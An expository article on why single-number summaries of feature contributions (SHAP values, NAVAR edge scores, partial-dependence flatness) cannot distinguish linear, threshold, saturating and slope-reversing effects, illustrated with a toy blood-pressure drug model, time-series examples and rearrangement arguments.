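# Why single-number summaries of feature contributions cannot tell threshold, saturating and sign-changing effects apart

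## Feature contributions and the shapes an effect can take

A feature contribution is the amount that one input, or feature, of a predictive model adds to one of its predictions, measured from a baseline. A feature might be a patient's age or a country's literacy rate. A model with ten features and a thousand cases yields ten thousand contributions, so analysts usually compress them into one number per feature, often the standard deviation or the average absolute size, and rank the features by it. The ranking shows how strongly each feature moves the predictions, but it doesn't show the shape of the effect, such as whether every increase counts the same, whether nothing happens until the feature passes some minimum, or whether the effect levels off or turns around.

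### Two features, five patients

Take a made-up model that predicts how far a patient's blood pressure will fall, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), from the daily dose of a drug and the weekly hours of exercise:

$$\text{predicted fall} = 2 + f_1(\text{dose}) + f_2(\text{exercise})$$

The model is additive, so its prediction is a constant plus a separate function of each feature, called a component function. Here, $f_1$ equals 0 below 20 mg and 10 from 20 mg upward, and $f_2$ adds 1 for every hour of exercise.

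The raw values of $f_1$ and $f_2$ are unsuitable as contributions because the split between the constant and the components is arbitrary. Adding 3 to $f_1$ everywhere and subtracting 3 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. The usual remedy is to centre each component by subtracting its average, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) do in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. Over the five patients below, $f_1$ averages 6 and $f_2$ averages 2, so the average prediction is 2 + 6 + 2 = 10.

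| Patient | Dose (mg) | Exercise (hours) | Prediction | Dose contribution | Exercise contribution | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 5 | −6 | 1 | −5 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 2 | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 30 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 40 | 1 | 13 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

In every row, the contributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. For patient A, that is 5 − 10 = −5. This is because the average prediction is the constant plus the averages of the components, so subtracting it from a prediction cancels the constant and leaves the sum of the centred components.

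These numbers depend on the baseline. Patient A's −6 means that the dose term gives A 6 mmHg less than it gives the average patient in this group. It doesn't mean that the drug does harm, or that going without it raises blood pressure by 6 mmHg. In a group where everybody takes 20 mg or more, all the dose contributions would be 0, although $f_1$ would be the same function.

The contributions of one feature over all cases form its contribution series. For dose the series is −6, −6, 4, 4, 4, and for exercise it is 1, −2, 0, 2, −1. The exercise series looks like noise when listed by patient, but it is a straight line when plotted against hours of exercise, rising from −2 at zero hours to 2 at four hours. The dose series, plotted against dose, is flat, then jumps by 10, then is flat again. Each plot is a response curve, which shows the contribution as a function of the feature's value. In an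 additive model, the response curve consists only of the contribution series and the matching feature values, so it is lost if the feature values are discarded. Five points determine the curve only partly. They place the dose jump somewhere between 10 and 20 mg, but not exactly where.

### SHAP values

Most models that win on accuracy are not additive, and have no component functions to read off. SHAP values are the most common substitute. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average prediction, which is the best guess for a case about which one knows nothing, and then reveal the case's features one at a time. Each feature gets the change in the expected prediction that its own arrival causes. Since that change can depend on which features arrived earlier, they average it over all possible orders. Written out, the SHAP value of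 feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. This is the Shapley formula from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The SHAP values of a case again sum to its prediction minus the average prediction.

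The model $x_1 x_2$, a product of two independent features that each average zero, is far from additive. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ the prediction is 6 and the baseline is 0. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected prediction at 0, because the other averages zero. The feature added second is therefore credited with the whole 6, and averaging over the two orders gives 3 to each. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) states the general result that, in a product of $d$ such features, each one receives the prediction divided by $d$, whatever its own value. If $x_2$ changes from 3 to −3, the contribution of $x_1$ drops from 3 to −3, although $x_1$ is still 2. A plot of the contributions against $x_1$ is therefore a scatter of points that doesn't follow a single curve.

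Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) show in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a SHAP value is the feature's own component plus an equal share of every interaction in which the feature takes part, so half of each two-way interaction and a third of each three-way one. Günther and colleagues show a consequence of this in a heart-disease model. Among patients similar to a given one, the SHAP value of age rises with age, but raising that patient's age while holding everything else fixed lowers the prediction. The SHAP values of the other features also change with age, and a plot for age alone leaves those changes out.

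An additive model has no interactions to divide among the features. For patient A, the expected prediction starts at 10, with unknown features averaged over the five patients. Revealing the dose first lowers it to 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, a change of −6, and then revealing the exercise raises it to 5, a change of 1. In the other order, exercise raises it from 10 to 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 and the dose lowers it to 5, so the changes are again 1 and −6, as in the table. Each feature changes the expected prediction by its centred component in either order, so averaging over the orders gives that same component.

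Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for additive models in general, provided that either the features are independent of one another or the contributions are computed with interventional SHAP, the version in the widely used *shap* software package. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the values of the known features, and the result then holds however strongly the features depend on each other. Observational SHAP instead draws them from their distribution given the known features. If patients on high doses also tended to exercise more, learning the dose would raise the expected exercise too, and some of the effect of exercise would be attributed to the dose.

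Narrower versions of the result are older. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, noted that their Shapley-based method agrees with the usual additive-model methods when the model is additive. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) shows that in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, $\beta_j(x_j - E[x_j])$. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves that if a feature enters a boosted-trees model additively, its SHAP values lie on its effect curve, up to a vertical shift, so two cases with the same feature value get the same SHAP value. In Mayer's insurance-claims example, only two of the ten features entered the model additively. The SHAP values of those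 two formed clean curves, while those of other features scattered vertically.

Conversely, as Günther and colleagues point out, if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model must be additive, because the SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction. If the features are independent or the SHAP values are interventional, what is true of an additive model's centred components is therefore also true of its SHAP values.

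A feature's contribution can be 0 at one point on its curve even though the feature affects the prediction. Patient C has an exercise contribution of 0 because C exercises for the average number of hours, not because exercise has no effect on C's prediction. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of the function $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, whose SHAP values are its two terms. The first term is zero at some values of $x_1$, but the function still depends on $x_1$.

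### Contributions in time series

Much of the argument about shapes comes from work on time series, where the features are the past values of several series and the target is the next value of one of them. The standard linear tool is vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each series from a weighted sum of the past values of all of them. Bussmann, Nys and Latré (2020), in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series*, keep the sum over series and replace the weights with neural networks. Their model, NAVAR, predicts series $j$ at time $t$ as

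$$\hat{X}^{(j)}_t = \beta_j + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{ij}\bigl(X^{(i)}_{t-K}, \ldots, X^{(i)}_{t-1}\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the number of series. A lag is the number of time steps between a past value and the value to predict, and $K$ is the longest lag the model uses. Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, fit NAVAR to yearly data on 113 countries with $K = 8$, so the contribution of civil society to a country's democracy level in 2010 depends on its civil society from 2002 to 2009. The value of $f_{ij}$ at time $t$ is the contribution of series $i$ to series $j$, and its values over all time steps (and all countries, if there are several) make up the contribution series. VAR is the special case in which every $f_{ij}$ is linear.

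A directed edge $i \to j$ means that the past of series $i$ helps predict series $j$. If it doesn't help, the function $f_{ij}$ should be constant. The edge $j \to i$ has its own function, so the effect of civil society on democracy can have a different shape from the effect of democracy on civil society.

NAVAR adds up contributions across series but not across lags, and this complicates the tidy picture from the five patients. Inside one $f_{ij}$ the past values can combine freely. Bussmann and colleagues test a case where one series depends on the product of another's values two and four steps back. No curve over a single value can represent that contribution exactly, and the most recent value, one step back, plays no direct part in it. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series*, define the response curve of an edge as the average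 contribution among the time steps at which the source's latest value was $x$:

$$g_{ij}(x) = E\bigl[\,f_{ij}(X^{(i)}_{t-K}, \ldots, X^{(i)}_{t-1}) \mid X^{(i)}_{t-1} = x\,\bigr]$$

With one lag, this curve is the plot of the contribution series against the feature. With several lags, that plot is a scatter and the curve is an average through it, which misses more when the older values matter more.

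NAVAR can recover curved effects in at least one simulated system. Bussmann and colleagues tested it on three series over 4,000 time steps, with a cosine, a hyperbolic tangent, a sine and an absolute value among the true effects. They found that the learned contributions closely followed the true functions and hardly varied for pairs with no link. This was a clean system with a single lag, so the result does not show that NAVAR will always recover such effects.

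Both groups use "causal" in a restricted sense common in this literature, which goes back to the economist Clive Granger. One series Granger-causes another if the past of all the series together predicts the second one better than the same past with the first series left out. A falling barometer passes this test for storms if the data contain no other measure of air pressure, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. Approaches of this kind therefore assume causal sufficiency, roughly that the data include every common cause of the series in them. Kuskova and colleagues state that their edges are predictive and do not describe interventions, and Coppedge and colleagues also disclaim counterfactual causation.

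### Four shapes

Kuskova and colleagues compare linear, thresholded, saturating and sign-changing effects. "Slope reversal" is a less ambiguous name for the last, because the centred contribution of a rising linear effect also changes sign. The table below gives the simplest formula for each effect, up to a constant, since centring moves a curve up or down without changing its shape. The last two columns continue the blood-pressure drug example. A clinic has 40 mg a day to divide among four patients who currently take none, and the figures are the total fall in blood pressure, in mmHg, that the drug is predicted to add under each way of dividing it.

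| Shape | Formula for $g(x)$ | Constants in the example | 10 mg to each of four | 20 mg to each of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $bx$ | $b = 0.5$ | 20 | 20 |
| Threshold | $0$ if $x < c$, and $a$ if $x \geq c$ | $a = 10$, $c = 20$ | 0 | 20 |
| Saturating | $b \min(x, c)$ | $b = 1$, $c = 10$ | 40 | 20 |
| Slope reversal | $b\,(c - \lvert x - c \rvert)$ | $b = 1$, $c = 10$ | 40 | 0 |

The arithmetic is valid only if changing a patient's dose moves the patient along the curve. Researchers can test this for a drug with a randomised trial, but not with a Granger-style fit to historical data. Anyone who wants to act on a curve fitted that way needs a separate reason to believe that changing the input would have the effect the curve shows.

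Under the linear effect, each milligram adds the same amount whichever patient gets it, so the clinic can divide the supply however it likes. Under the threshold effect, a dose below the minimum does nothing. If the clinic has only enough to bring two of its four patients up to the minimum, an even split wastes the whole supply, and it should treat two patients and give the other two none. A threshold effect can jump at $c$ or climb gradually from zero there. In a political example from Kuskova and colleagues, civil liberties improve elections only once a country has passed a moderate institutional baseline, while judicial constraints on the government improve them by the same amount at every level. A reformer in a country below the baseline would have reason to start with judicial constraints.

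Saturation reverses the clinic's advice. The first 10 mg produce the whole effect, so the drug does more good in small doses spread across more patients, and a patient already on 30 mg could drop to 10 mg without losing any benefit. Coppedge and colleagues mention institutional reforms with diminishing returns as an example. Real curves often flatten gradually, like the hyperbolic tangent in the NAVAR simulation, and so have no exact cut-off.

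When the slope reverses, whether to recommend more or less depends on the patient's current dose. An extra 5 mg helps someone on 5 mg but sets back someone on 15 mg, so the clinic needs a target dose rather than a direction. The curve can also fall first and then rise, like the square of a feature that is symmetric around zero, an example given in *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The best straight line through that curve is flat, so a linear model would show no effect. Coppedge and colleagues describe something similar in their country data, where the linear model detects no direct effect of GDP per capita on democracy, while NAVAR detects one whose direction varies with the level of development.

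## How a series of contributions becomes one number

For the five patients, dose contributed −6, −6, 4, 4 and 4 mmHg to the predictions, and exercise contributed 1, −2, 0, 2 and −1 mmHg. The table below shows four common ways to reduce each series to one number, where $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ are one feature's contributions and $\bar c$ is their average.

| Scalar summary | Formula | Dose | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
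| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)^2}$ | 4.90 | 1.41 |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)^2$ | 24 | 2 |
| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lvert c_t \rvert$ | 4.80 | 1.20 |
| Maximum absolute value | $\max_t \lvert c_t \rvert$ | 6 | 2 |

Dose comes first in every row, but its lead ranges from a factor of 3 for the maximum to a factor of 12 for the variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so ranking features by either one always gives the same order.

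The other summaries can rank features differently. Suppose that among 100 patients one feature contributes 1 to half of the predictions and −1 to the other half, while a rare gene variant adds 20 to the prediction for a single patient. After centring, the variant contributes 19.8 to that patient's prediction and −0.2 to everybody else's. Its mean absolute value is 0.40, against 1 for the common feature, so it ranks second. It ranks first by standard deviation, at 1.99 against 1, and by maximum, at 19.8 against 1.

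The *shap* package uses the mean absolute value by default, and its bar plot shows this value as each feature's global importance. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, ordering features this way favours broad average impact over rare but large impacts, and ordering by the maximum instead helps find features that matter a lot to individual people.

The mean absolute value also depends on the baseline, while the standard deviation doesn't. For patients C, D and E, the dose contributes 4 mmHg each, still measured from the average of all five patients. The mean absolute value of these three contributions is 4 mmHg, which is how far the dose puts each patient above that average. Their standard deviation is 0 because the dose makes no difference among the three patients.

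### Why NAVAR uses the standard deviation

Bussmann and colleagues rescale every time series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, train the model, and then score the edge $i \to j$ by the standard deviation of its contribution series:

$$\text{score}(i \to j) = \operatorname{sd}\bigl(c^{\,i \to j}_{K+1}, \ldots, c^{\,i \to j}_{T}\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the number of time steps, and the series of contributions starts at $K+1$ because the first prediction needs $K$ past values. The reasoning behind the standard deviation is that an input series with a large influence will make contributions that vary widely over time, while one with no influence will contribute a constant amount. That constant needn't be zero, because the split between $\beta_j$ and $f_{ij}$ is arbitrary. The standard deviation is 0 for any constant, so it suits this purpose better than the mean absolute value of the raw contributions.

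One test of the idea used a simulation in which one series depends on a product of another's past values. After a model with eight lags was fitted, the older inputs were masked and then restored one lag at a time. Each lag with a true effect clearly raised the standard deviation and reduced the prediction error when restored, while the other lags changed neither by much.

However, the argument only covers scores of 0. In an additive model, a score of 0 means that the contribution never changed in the observed data, but an edge scoring 0.2 doesn't necessarily matter twice as much as one scoring 0.1.

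For a linear effect, the higher numbers do have a simple meaning. If the centred contribution is $b(x - \bar x)$, then

$$\operatorname{sd}(c) = \lvert b \rvert \cdot \operatorname{sd}(x)$$

so dividing the score by the feature's standard deviation gives back the size of the slope. For exercise, the hours have a standard deviation of 1.41 and so do the contributions, which gives a slope of 1 mmHg per hour. In a linear NAVAR model with one lag, the rescaling makes $\operatorname{sd}(x) = 1$ and the score is simply $\lvert b \rvert$. The only thing missing is the direction, since a slope of −1 would produce the same score. But this works only for somebody who already knows that the effect is linear, because curves of different shapes can have the same standard deviation.

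### The flatness of a partial dependence curve

An older summary starts from a partial dependence curve instead of a contribution series. The curve shows the average prediction when every case gets the same value of one feature and keeps its own values of the others. For example, setting all five patients' doses to 20 mg, leaving their exercise unchanged and averaging the five predictions gives 14. The curve's values at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 mg are 4, 4, 14, 14 and 14.

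Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, treat a feature as unimportant if this curve is flat. Their measure of importance is the standard deviation of the curve's values,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl(\bar f(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\bar f(x_l)\Bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar f(x_1), \ldots, \bar f(x_k)$ are the heights of the curve at the $k$ distinct values of the feature. For categories they use the range divided by four, a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The dose curve scores 5.48, and differs from the 4.90 in the first table only because the formula divides by $k - 1$ instead of $k$.

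The two measures respond differently when some doses are more common than others. If five more patients join on 40 mg, the standard deviation of the contributions falls from 4.90 to 4, because most patients now get the same contribution. The flatness measure stays at 5.48, since 40 mg is still one point on the curve. Which is better depends on whether the goal is to describe the effect on this group of patients or the function over its whole range.

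Greenwell and colleagues show that for a linear model with independent features spread uniformly over the same range, their measure is again the absolute slope times a constant. In a simulation with slopes of 3 and −5, the ratio of the two scores was 1.65, close to the true 1.67. On a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, their ranking closely matched the one built into the model. They also consider it an advantage that the analyst has to produce the curves anyway and so will look at the shapes as well as the scores.

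An importance measure based on the partial dependence curve can miss an interaction completely. In the model $x_1 x_2$ with independent features that average zero, the partial dependence curve of $x_1$ is flat at 0, so $x_1$ gets an importance of 0. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 x_2 / 2$, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 if both features have variance 1.

### What goes into the squared score

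The score of a time-series edge mixes two kinds of variation, which Kuskova and colleagues separate in *Function-Valued Causal Influence*. Write the contribution at time $t$ as

$$c_t = g(x_{t-1}) + r_t$$

where $g$ is the edge's response curve and $r_t$ is whatever remains. Since the curve is an average of the contributions at each latest value, $r_t$ averages zero at each value of $x_{t-1}$. It is therefore uncorrelated with $g(x_{t-1})$, and the variances of uncorrelated terms add up:

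$$\operatorname{Var}(c_t) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(g(x_{t-1})\bigr) + E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(c_t \mid x_{t-1})\bigr]$$

By the law of total variance, the squared score equals the variance of the response curve plus the average variance among time steps that share the same latest value. The score is therefore never smaller than the standard deviation of the curve.

For example, suppose the contribution is $x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_{t-2}$, where $x$ is a Gaussian series with variance 1. Each value of $x$ is 0.6 times the previous one plus independent noise, so neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.6.

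- The total variance is $1 + 0.5^2 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.85$, where the last term comes from the correlation between the two lags.
- When the latest value is $x$, the one before it averages $0.6x$. The response curve is therefore $x + 0.5 \times 0.6x = 1.3x$, with variance $1.3^2 = 1.69$.
- Around that average, the older value still varies with variance $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. Its weight of 0.5 turns this into $0.25 \times 0.64 = 0.16$.

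The second part, 0.16 in this example, arises because time steps with the same latest value can have different older values, and the older value has a real effect here. Kuskova and colleagues call this part "within-state residual noise", but a trained NAVAR model always gives the same contribution for the same eight past values, so none of the 0.16 is noise in the contribution. With a single lag, the second part is exactly zero.

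The first part doesn't measure the latest value alone either. The curve's slope is 1.3, although the latest value's weight is only 1, because a high value today usually follows a high value yesterday. The table below applies the same arithmetic to other weights.

| Contribution | Squared score | From the response curve | From older values at a fixed latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{t-1}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
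| $x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_{t-2}$ | 1.85 | 1.69 | 0.16 |
| $x_{t-1} - 0.5\,x_{t-2}$ | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| $x_{t-2}$ | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In the last row, 64% of the squared score lies off the curve, even though the effect is perfectly linear and just arrives one step later. Treating that share as noise would discard most of the effect. The first and last rows have the same score, so the score also doesn't show when an effect arrives.

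Even the name "NAVAR score" refers to more than one formula. In *Beyond Coefficients*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) give each lag its own function and define the score as the sum of the separate variances, although one of the paper's figure captions describes it as a standard deviation. This sum leaves out the correlation between lags, so the second and third rows of the table would both get $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, while their actual variances are 1.85 and 0.65.

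The law of total variance also applies to SHAP values, with the feature's own value in place of $x_{t-1}$. For the model $x_1 x_2$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ averages zero at every value of $x_1$, so all of its variance, 0.25, comes from the interaction with $x_2$.

### Finding edges

The scores are still useful for NAVAR's original purpose, finding out which series influence which. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

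In their 2020 paper, Bussmann and colleagues tested NAVAR on CauseMe, a platform of benchmark data for the earth sciences, against methods that included SELVAR and SLARAC, two variants of linear VAR that had won a climate competition the year before. These are some of the results for the version of NAVAR with simple feedforward networks:

| CauseMe data | NAVAR | Linear VAR | SELVAR | SLARAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
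| Simulated nonlinear, 3 series | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Simulated nonlinear, 20 series | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Climate (linear), 40 series | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Weather | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| River run-off | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

NAVAR did best on data with nonlinear effects and many series, but SLARAC clearly beat it on the linear climate data. On DREAM3, a set of five simulated gene networks with 100 genes each, NAVAR beat every other method in the comparison on all five networks. Its best AUROC values there ranged from about 0.60 to 0.72, so on the hardest networks it ranked a true edge above an absent one only about 60% of the time.

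These results compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing the standard deviation over another summary. They also measure only how well a method ranks true edges above absent ones, so a method could get a perfect AUROC without distinguishing a threshold effect from a linear one. Kuskova and colleagues, the sharpest critics of scalar scores in this literature, still recommend them for coarse screening.

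### A SHAP average of zero for a feature that matters

Screening requires, at a minimum, that a feature with a score of zero be safe to drop, and SHAP values don't guarantee this. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a model's predictions can depend on a feature whose mean absolute SHAP value is exactly 0.

One example has two features, and all the data lie on a ring in the plane. On the ring, the function clearly varies with feature 1, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is 0 at every point. This can happen because interventional SHAP combines one feature's value from the case being explained with the other feature's value from other cases. Many of these combinations fall inside or outside the ring, where there are no data, so the function's values there can be chosen to cancel the effect on the ring. Linear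 programming can find suitable values because SHAP values are linear in the values of the function.

Four cases are enough to see the cancellation. Let the function be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$$

and let the data be the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common. At each of these points the prediction equals $x_1$. Now compute the SHAP value of $x_1$ at (1, 0), starting from the average prediction of 0.

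At the point (1, 0), if SHAP reveals $x_1 = 1$ first, it averages the function over the values of $x_2$ in the data. Half the data have $x_2 = 0$, which gives 1, and the other half have $x_2 = \pm 1$, which gives −3, so the expected prediction falls from 0 to −1. If SHAP reveals $x_2 = 0$ first, the expected prediction stays at 0, and revealing $x_1$ then raises it to 1. The two changes from revealing $x_1$, −1 and 1, average to 0, which is its SHAP value. The same thing happens with opposite signs at (−1, 0), and at the other two points both changes are 0.

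So $x_1$ gets a mean absolute SHAP value of 0 and $x_2$ gets 0.5, even though a model that used only $x_1$ would make the same predictions on all the data. The −3 comes from points such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. This keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features, so the shuffled data cover combinations missing from the original data. In the four-point example, the points (±1, ±1) now make up about a quarter of the data, and $x_1$ has a SHAP value of 2 or −2 there. With enough shuffled data, the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ comes to 0.5, the same as for $x_2$.

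They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere in this extended region, the function doesn't depend on the feature there. They also prove a bound for small nonzero values. Suppose the predictions lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function that doesn't use the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. A similar bound, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular method of approximating SHAP values.

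The bound is loose. Always predicting 0.5 already gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the theorem adds no information unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.0025. Shuffling also makes the resulting number depend partly on how the model behaves on cases that don't exist.

The proof shows that the failure is possible, but the examples don't show how often it happens in ordinary models, because their functions were built to produce it. The failure also requires both interactions and dependent features. In an additive model, the interventional SHAP value is the feature's centred component, so a mean absolute value of 0 does mean that the component is constant on the data. NAVAR models are additive, so their scores don't have this particular problem.

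### Testing whether a forecast needs the edge

A high score doesn't guarantee that an edge improves the forecasts. In *Beyond Coefficients*, Kuskova and colleagues test this by removing one edge's contribution from a trained NAVAR model, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the squared forecast errors with and without the edge on later data. They call the edge forecast-necessary if the average increase in error is large relative to its standard error, which they judge with the Diebold–Mariano test.

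A little algebra shows how this relates to the score. Let $e_t$ be the full model's error, the actual value minus the forecast. Removing the contribution $c_t$ from the forecast changes the error to $e_t + c_t$, so the squared error rises by

$$(e_t + c_t)^2 - e_t^2 = c_t^2 + 2e_t c_t$$

If the errors are unrelated to the contribution, the second term averages out, and for a contribution that averages zero the mean increase equals the squared score. A larger score would then always mean a larger loss. But the mean increase is smaller than the squared score when the contribution varies in ways that the new data don't support, because $e_t c_t$ is then negative on average and cancels part of $c_t^2$.

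The case study uses 16 democracy indicators for 139 countries, with 1990–2019 for training and 2020–2024 for testing. For predicting suffrage, equal access has a score of 0.0065 and equal protection 0.0056, but only equal protection passes the test ($p \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, against $p = 0.15$ for equal access). If the scores are standard deviations, their squares are about 0.000042 for equal access and 0.000032 for equal protection, while the reported increases in error are 0.000003 and 0.000018, respectively. On this reading, equal access produced very little of the improvement expected from its score.

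All these increases are tiny. The full model's error is 0.577, so even the "necessary" edge improves the forecast by only two or three thousandths of one percent (the figure is a range because the printed losses and the printed difference don't quite agree). "Necessary" here means only that the test can detect the improvement, however small.

The test also doesn't rule out that other features could replace the one removed. Suppose two series are identical, and the model gives each a weight of 0.5 when it could give one a weight of 1. Removing either contribution makes the forecasts worse, so both edges can pass, even though a retrained model could forecast just as well with only one of the series. Kuskova and colleagues list the lack of retraining among their limitations. The lack of retraining also distinguishes their test from Granger causality, which concerns the best possible forecast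 without the series.

Coppedge and colleagues apply the test to all 396 candidate edges in their data on 113 countries, and 160 pass. The effect of democracy on nonviolent campaigns has the largest score, 0.147, but fails, while edges with a tenth of that score pass. Some of the test data overlap with the years used for training, which could make the results look better than they should. When they repeated the test on strictly later data, the main findings held, and the only edges that stopped passing were ones they had already marked as provisional. They need a separate step to find the shape of each effect, because neither the score nor the test result shows whether an effect is a straight line or a threshold.

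## Why different response curves receive the same number

An analyst reduces a response curve to a score in two steps, starting from pairs of feature values and contributions. The first step drops the feature values, leaving a list of contributions, or equivalently their histogram. The second uses a formula such as the standard deviation to reduce the histogram to one number. The first step makes a rising effect look the same as a falling one, and the second makes a threshold look the same as a straight line. A better summary of the histogram can fix the second problem, but in general it can't recover which feature value went with each contribution.

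For the five patients, who exercise for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, the exercise contributions are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 mmHg respectively. Someone who didn't know which contribution belonged to which patient could match the contributions to the exercise values in 5! = 120 ways. One of these is the true rising line, one is a falling line, and the other 118 change direction at least once. All 120 have the same standard deviation, mean absolute value and maximum.

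### Dropping the feature values

The same thing happens with unlimited data. Suppose a feature $x$ takes all values between −1 and 1 equally often, and compare three effects:

$$g_1(x) = x, \qquad g_2(x) = -x, \qquad g_3(x) = 2|x| - 1$$

The first rises and the second falls. The third is V-shaped: it falls from 1 to −1 as $x$ goes from −1 to 0, and then climbs back to 1, so it is a slope reversal. To compare their histograms, take any level $s$ between −1 and 1 and work out how often each contribution exceeds it:

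- $P(x > s) = (1-s)/2$
- $P(-x > s) = P(x < -s) = (1-s)/2$
- $P(2|x| - 1 > s) = P\bigl(|x| > \tfrac{1+s}{2}\bigr) = 1 - \tfrac{1+s}{2} = (1-s)/2$

The three answers are the same at every level, so the three histograms are identical. So is every distribution-only summary, including the standard deviation (0.577), the mean absolute value (0.5), the maximum (1) and every percentile. A zigzag made of a hundred equal straight pieces between −1 and 1 also has this histogram, because the contributions on each piece cover the range evenly. An effect with this histogram can therefore change direction any number of times.

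Mathematicians call functions like these equimeasurable, or rearrangements of one another. Sweeney (2022), in *What is the Riesz Rearrangement Inequality?*, suggests picturing the area under a graph as thin columns and reshuffling them. Reshuffling changes the graph's shape but not the share of points above any given height.

In *Wiener-Luxemburg amalgam spaces revisited*, Kotalík (2026) states the general rule that if a transformation $\sigma$ leaves the distribution of $x$ unchanged, then $g(\sigma(x))$ and $g(x)$ are equimeasurable. This is because $g(\sigma(x))$ exceeds $s$ exactly when $\sigma(x)$ is in the set where $g$ exceeds $s$, and $\sigma(x)$ is in that set as often as $x$ is. In the example, $g(x) = x$, and $\sigma(x)$ is either $-x$ or $2|x| - 1$. Kotalík states the rule for nonnegative functions, but the same reasoning covers contributions of either sign.

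A textbook formula shows why the common summaries can't detect the reshuffling. *Rearrangements* (2010), a chapter of *Inequalities: A Journey into Linear Analysis*, writes the size of a function in terms of how often it exceeds each level. For contributions $c$, it reads

$$\bigl(E|c|^p\bigr)^{1/p} = \Bigl(p\int_0^\infty t^{\,p-1}\, P(|c| > t)\, dt\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

The right-hand side does not contain the feature values. With $p = 2$ and centred contributions, the formula gives the standard deviation, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum absolute value. The chapter assumes $p > 1$, but the formula also holds for $p = 1$, where it gives the mean absolute value. For the three effects above, $P(|c| > t) = 1 - t$, so $p = 1$ gives $\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = 1/2$. With $p = 2$, the integral is $2\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = 1/3$, whose square root is 0.577.

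Conversely, every curve with a given histogram is a reshuffling of the same sorted curve, as long as $x$ is continuous. This sorted curve is called the decreasing rearrangement. Any function on an interval has one, and it contains the function's values in order from largest to smallest. *Integral Inequalities for Equimeasurable Rearrangements* (1970) defines it for real-valued functions and refers to the closing chapter of a classic book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. The result follows from a theorem of J. V. Ryff, which Kotalík uses. Ryff's theorem is about functions that are never negative, so one first adds a constant to the contributions. Someone who knows the histogram and the distribution of $x$ therefore needs only the reshuffling to recover the curve.

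Reshuffling can't turn a straight line into a threshold effect, though. A threshold effect gives the same contribution to a range of feature values, which puts a spike in the histogram. Reshuffling can move the flat stretch to other values of $x$, but it can't remove the spike.

### Recovering an increasing curve from the histogram

If the effect is known to be increasing, the contributions can be matched to the feature values in only one way. The smallest contribution must belong to the smallest feature value, the next smallest to the next, and so on. In the drug example, the sorted doses are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 mg, and the sorted contributions are −6, −6, 4, 4 and 4 mmHg. Matching the two lists in order recovers the threshold curve exactly.

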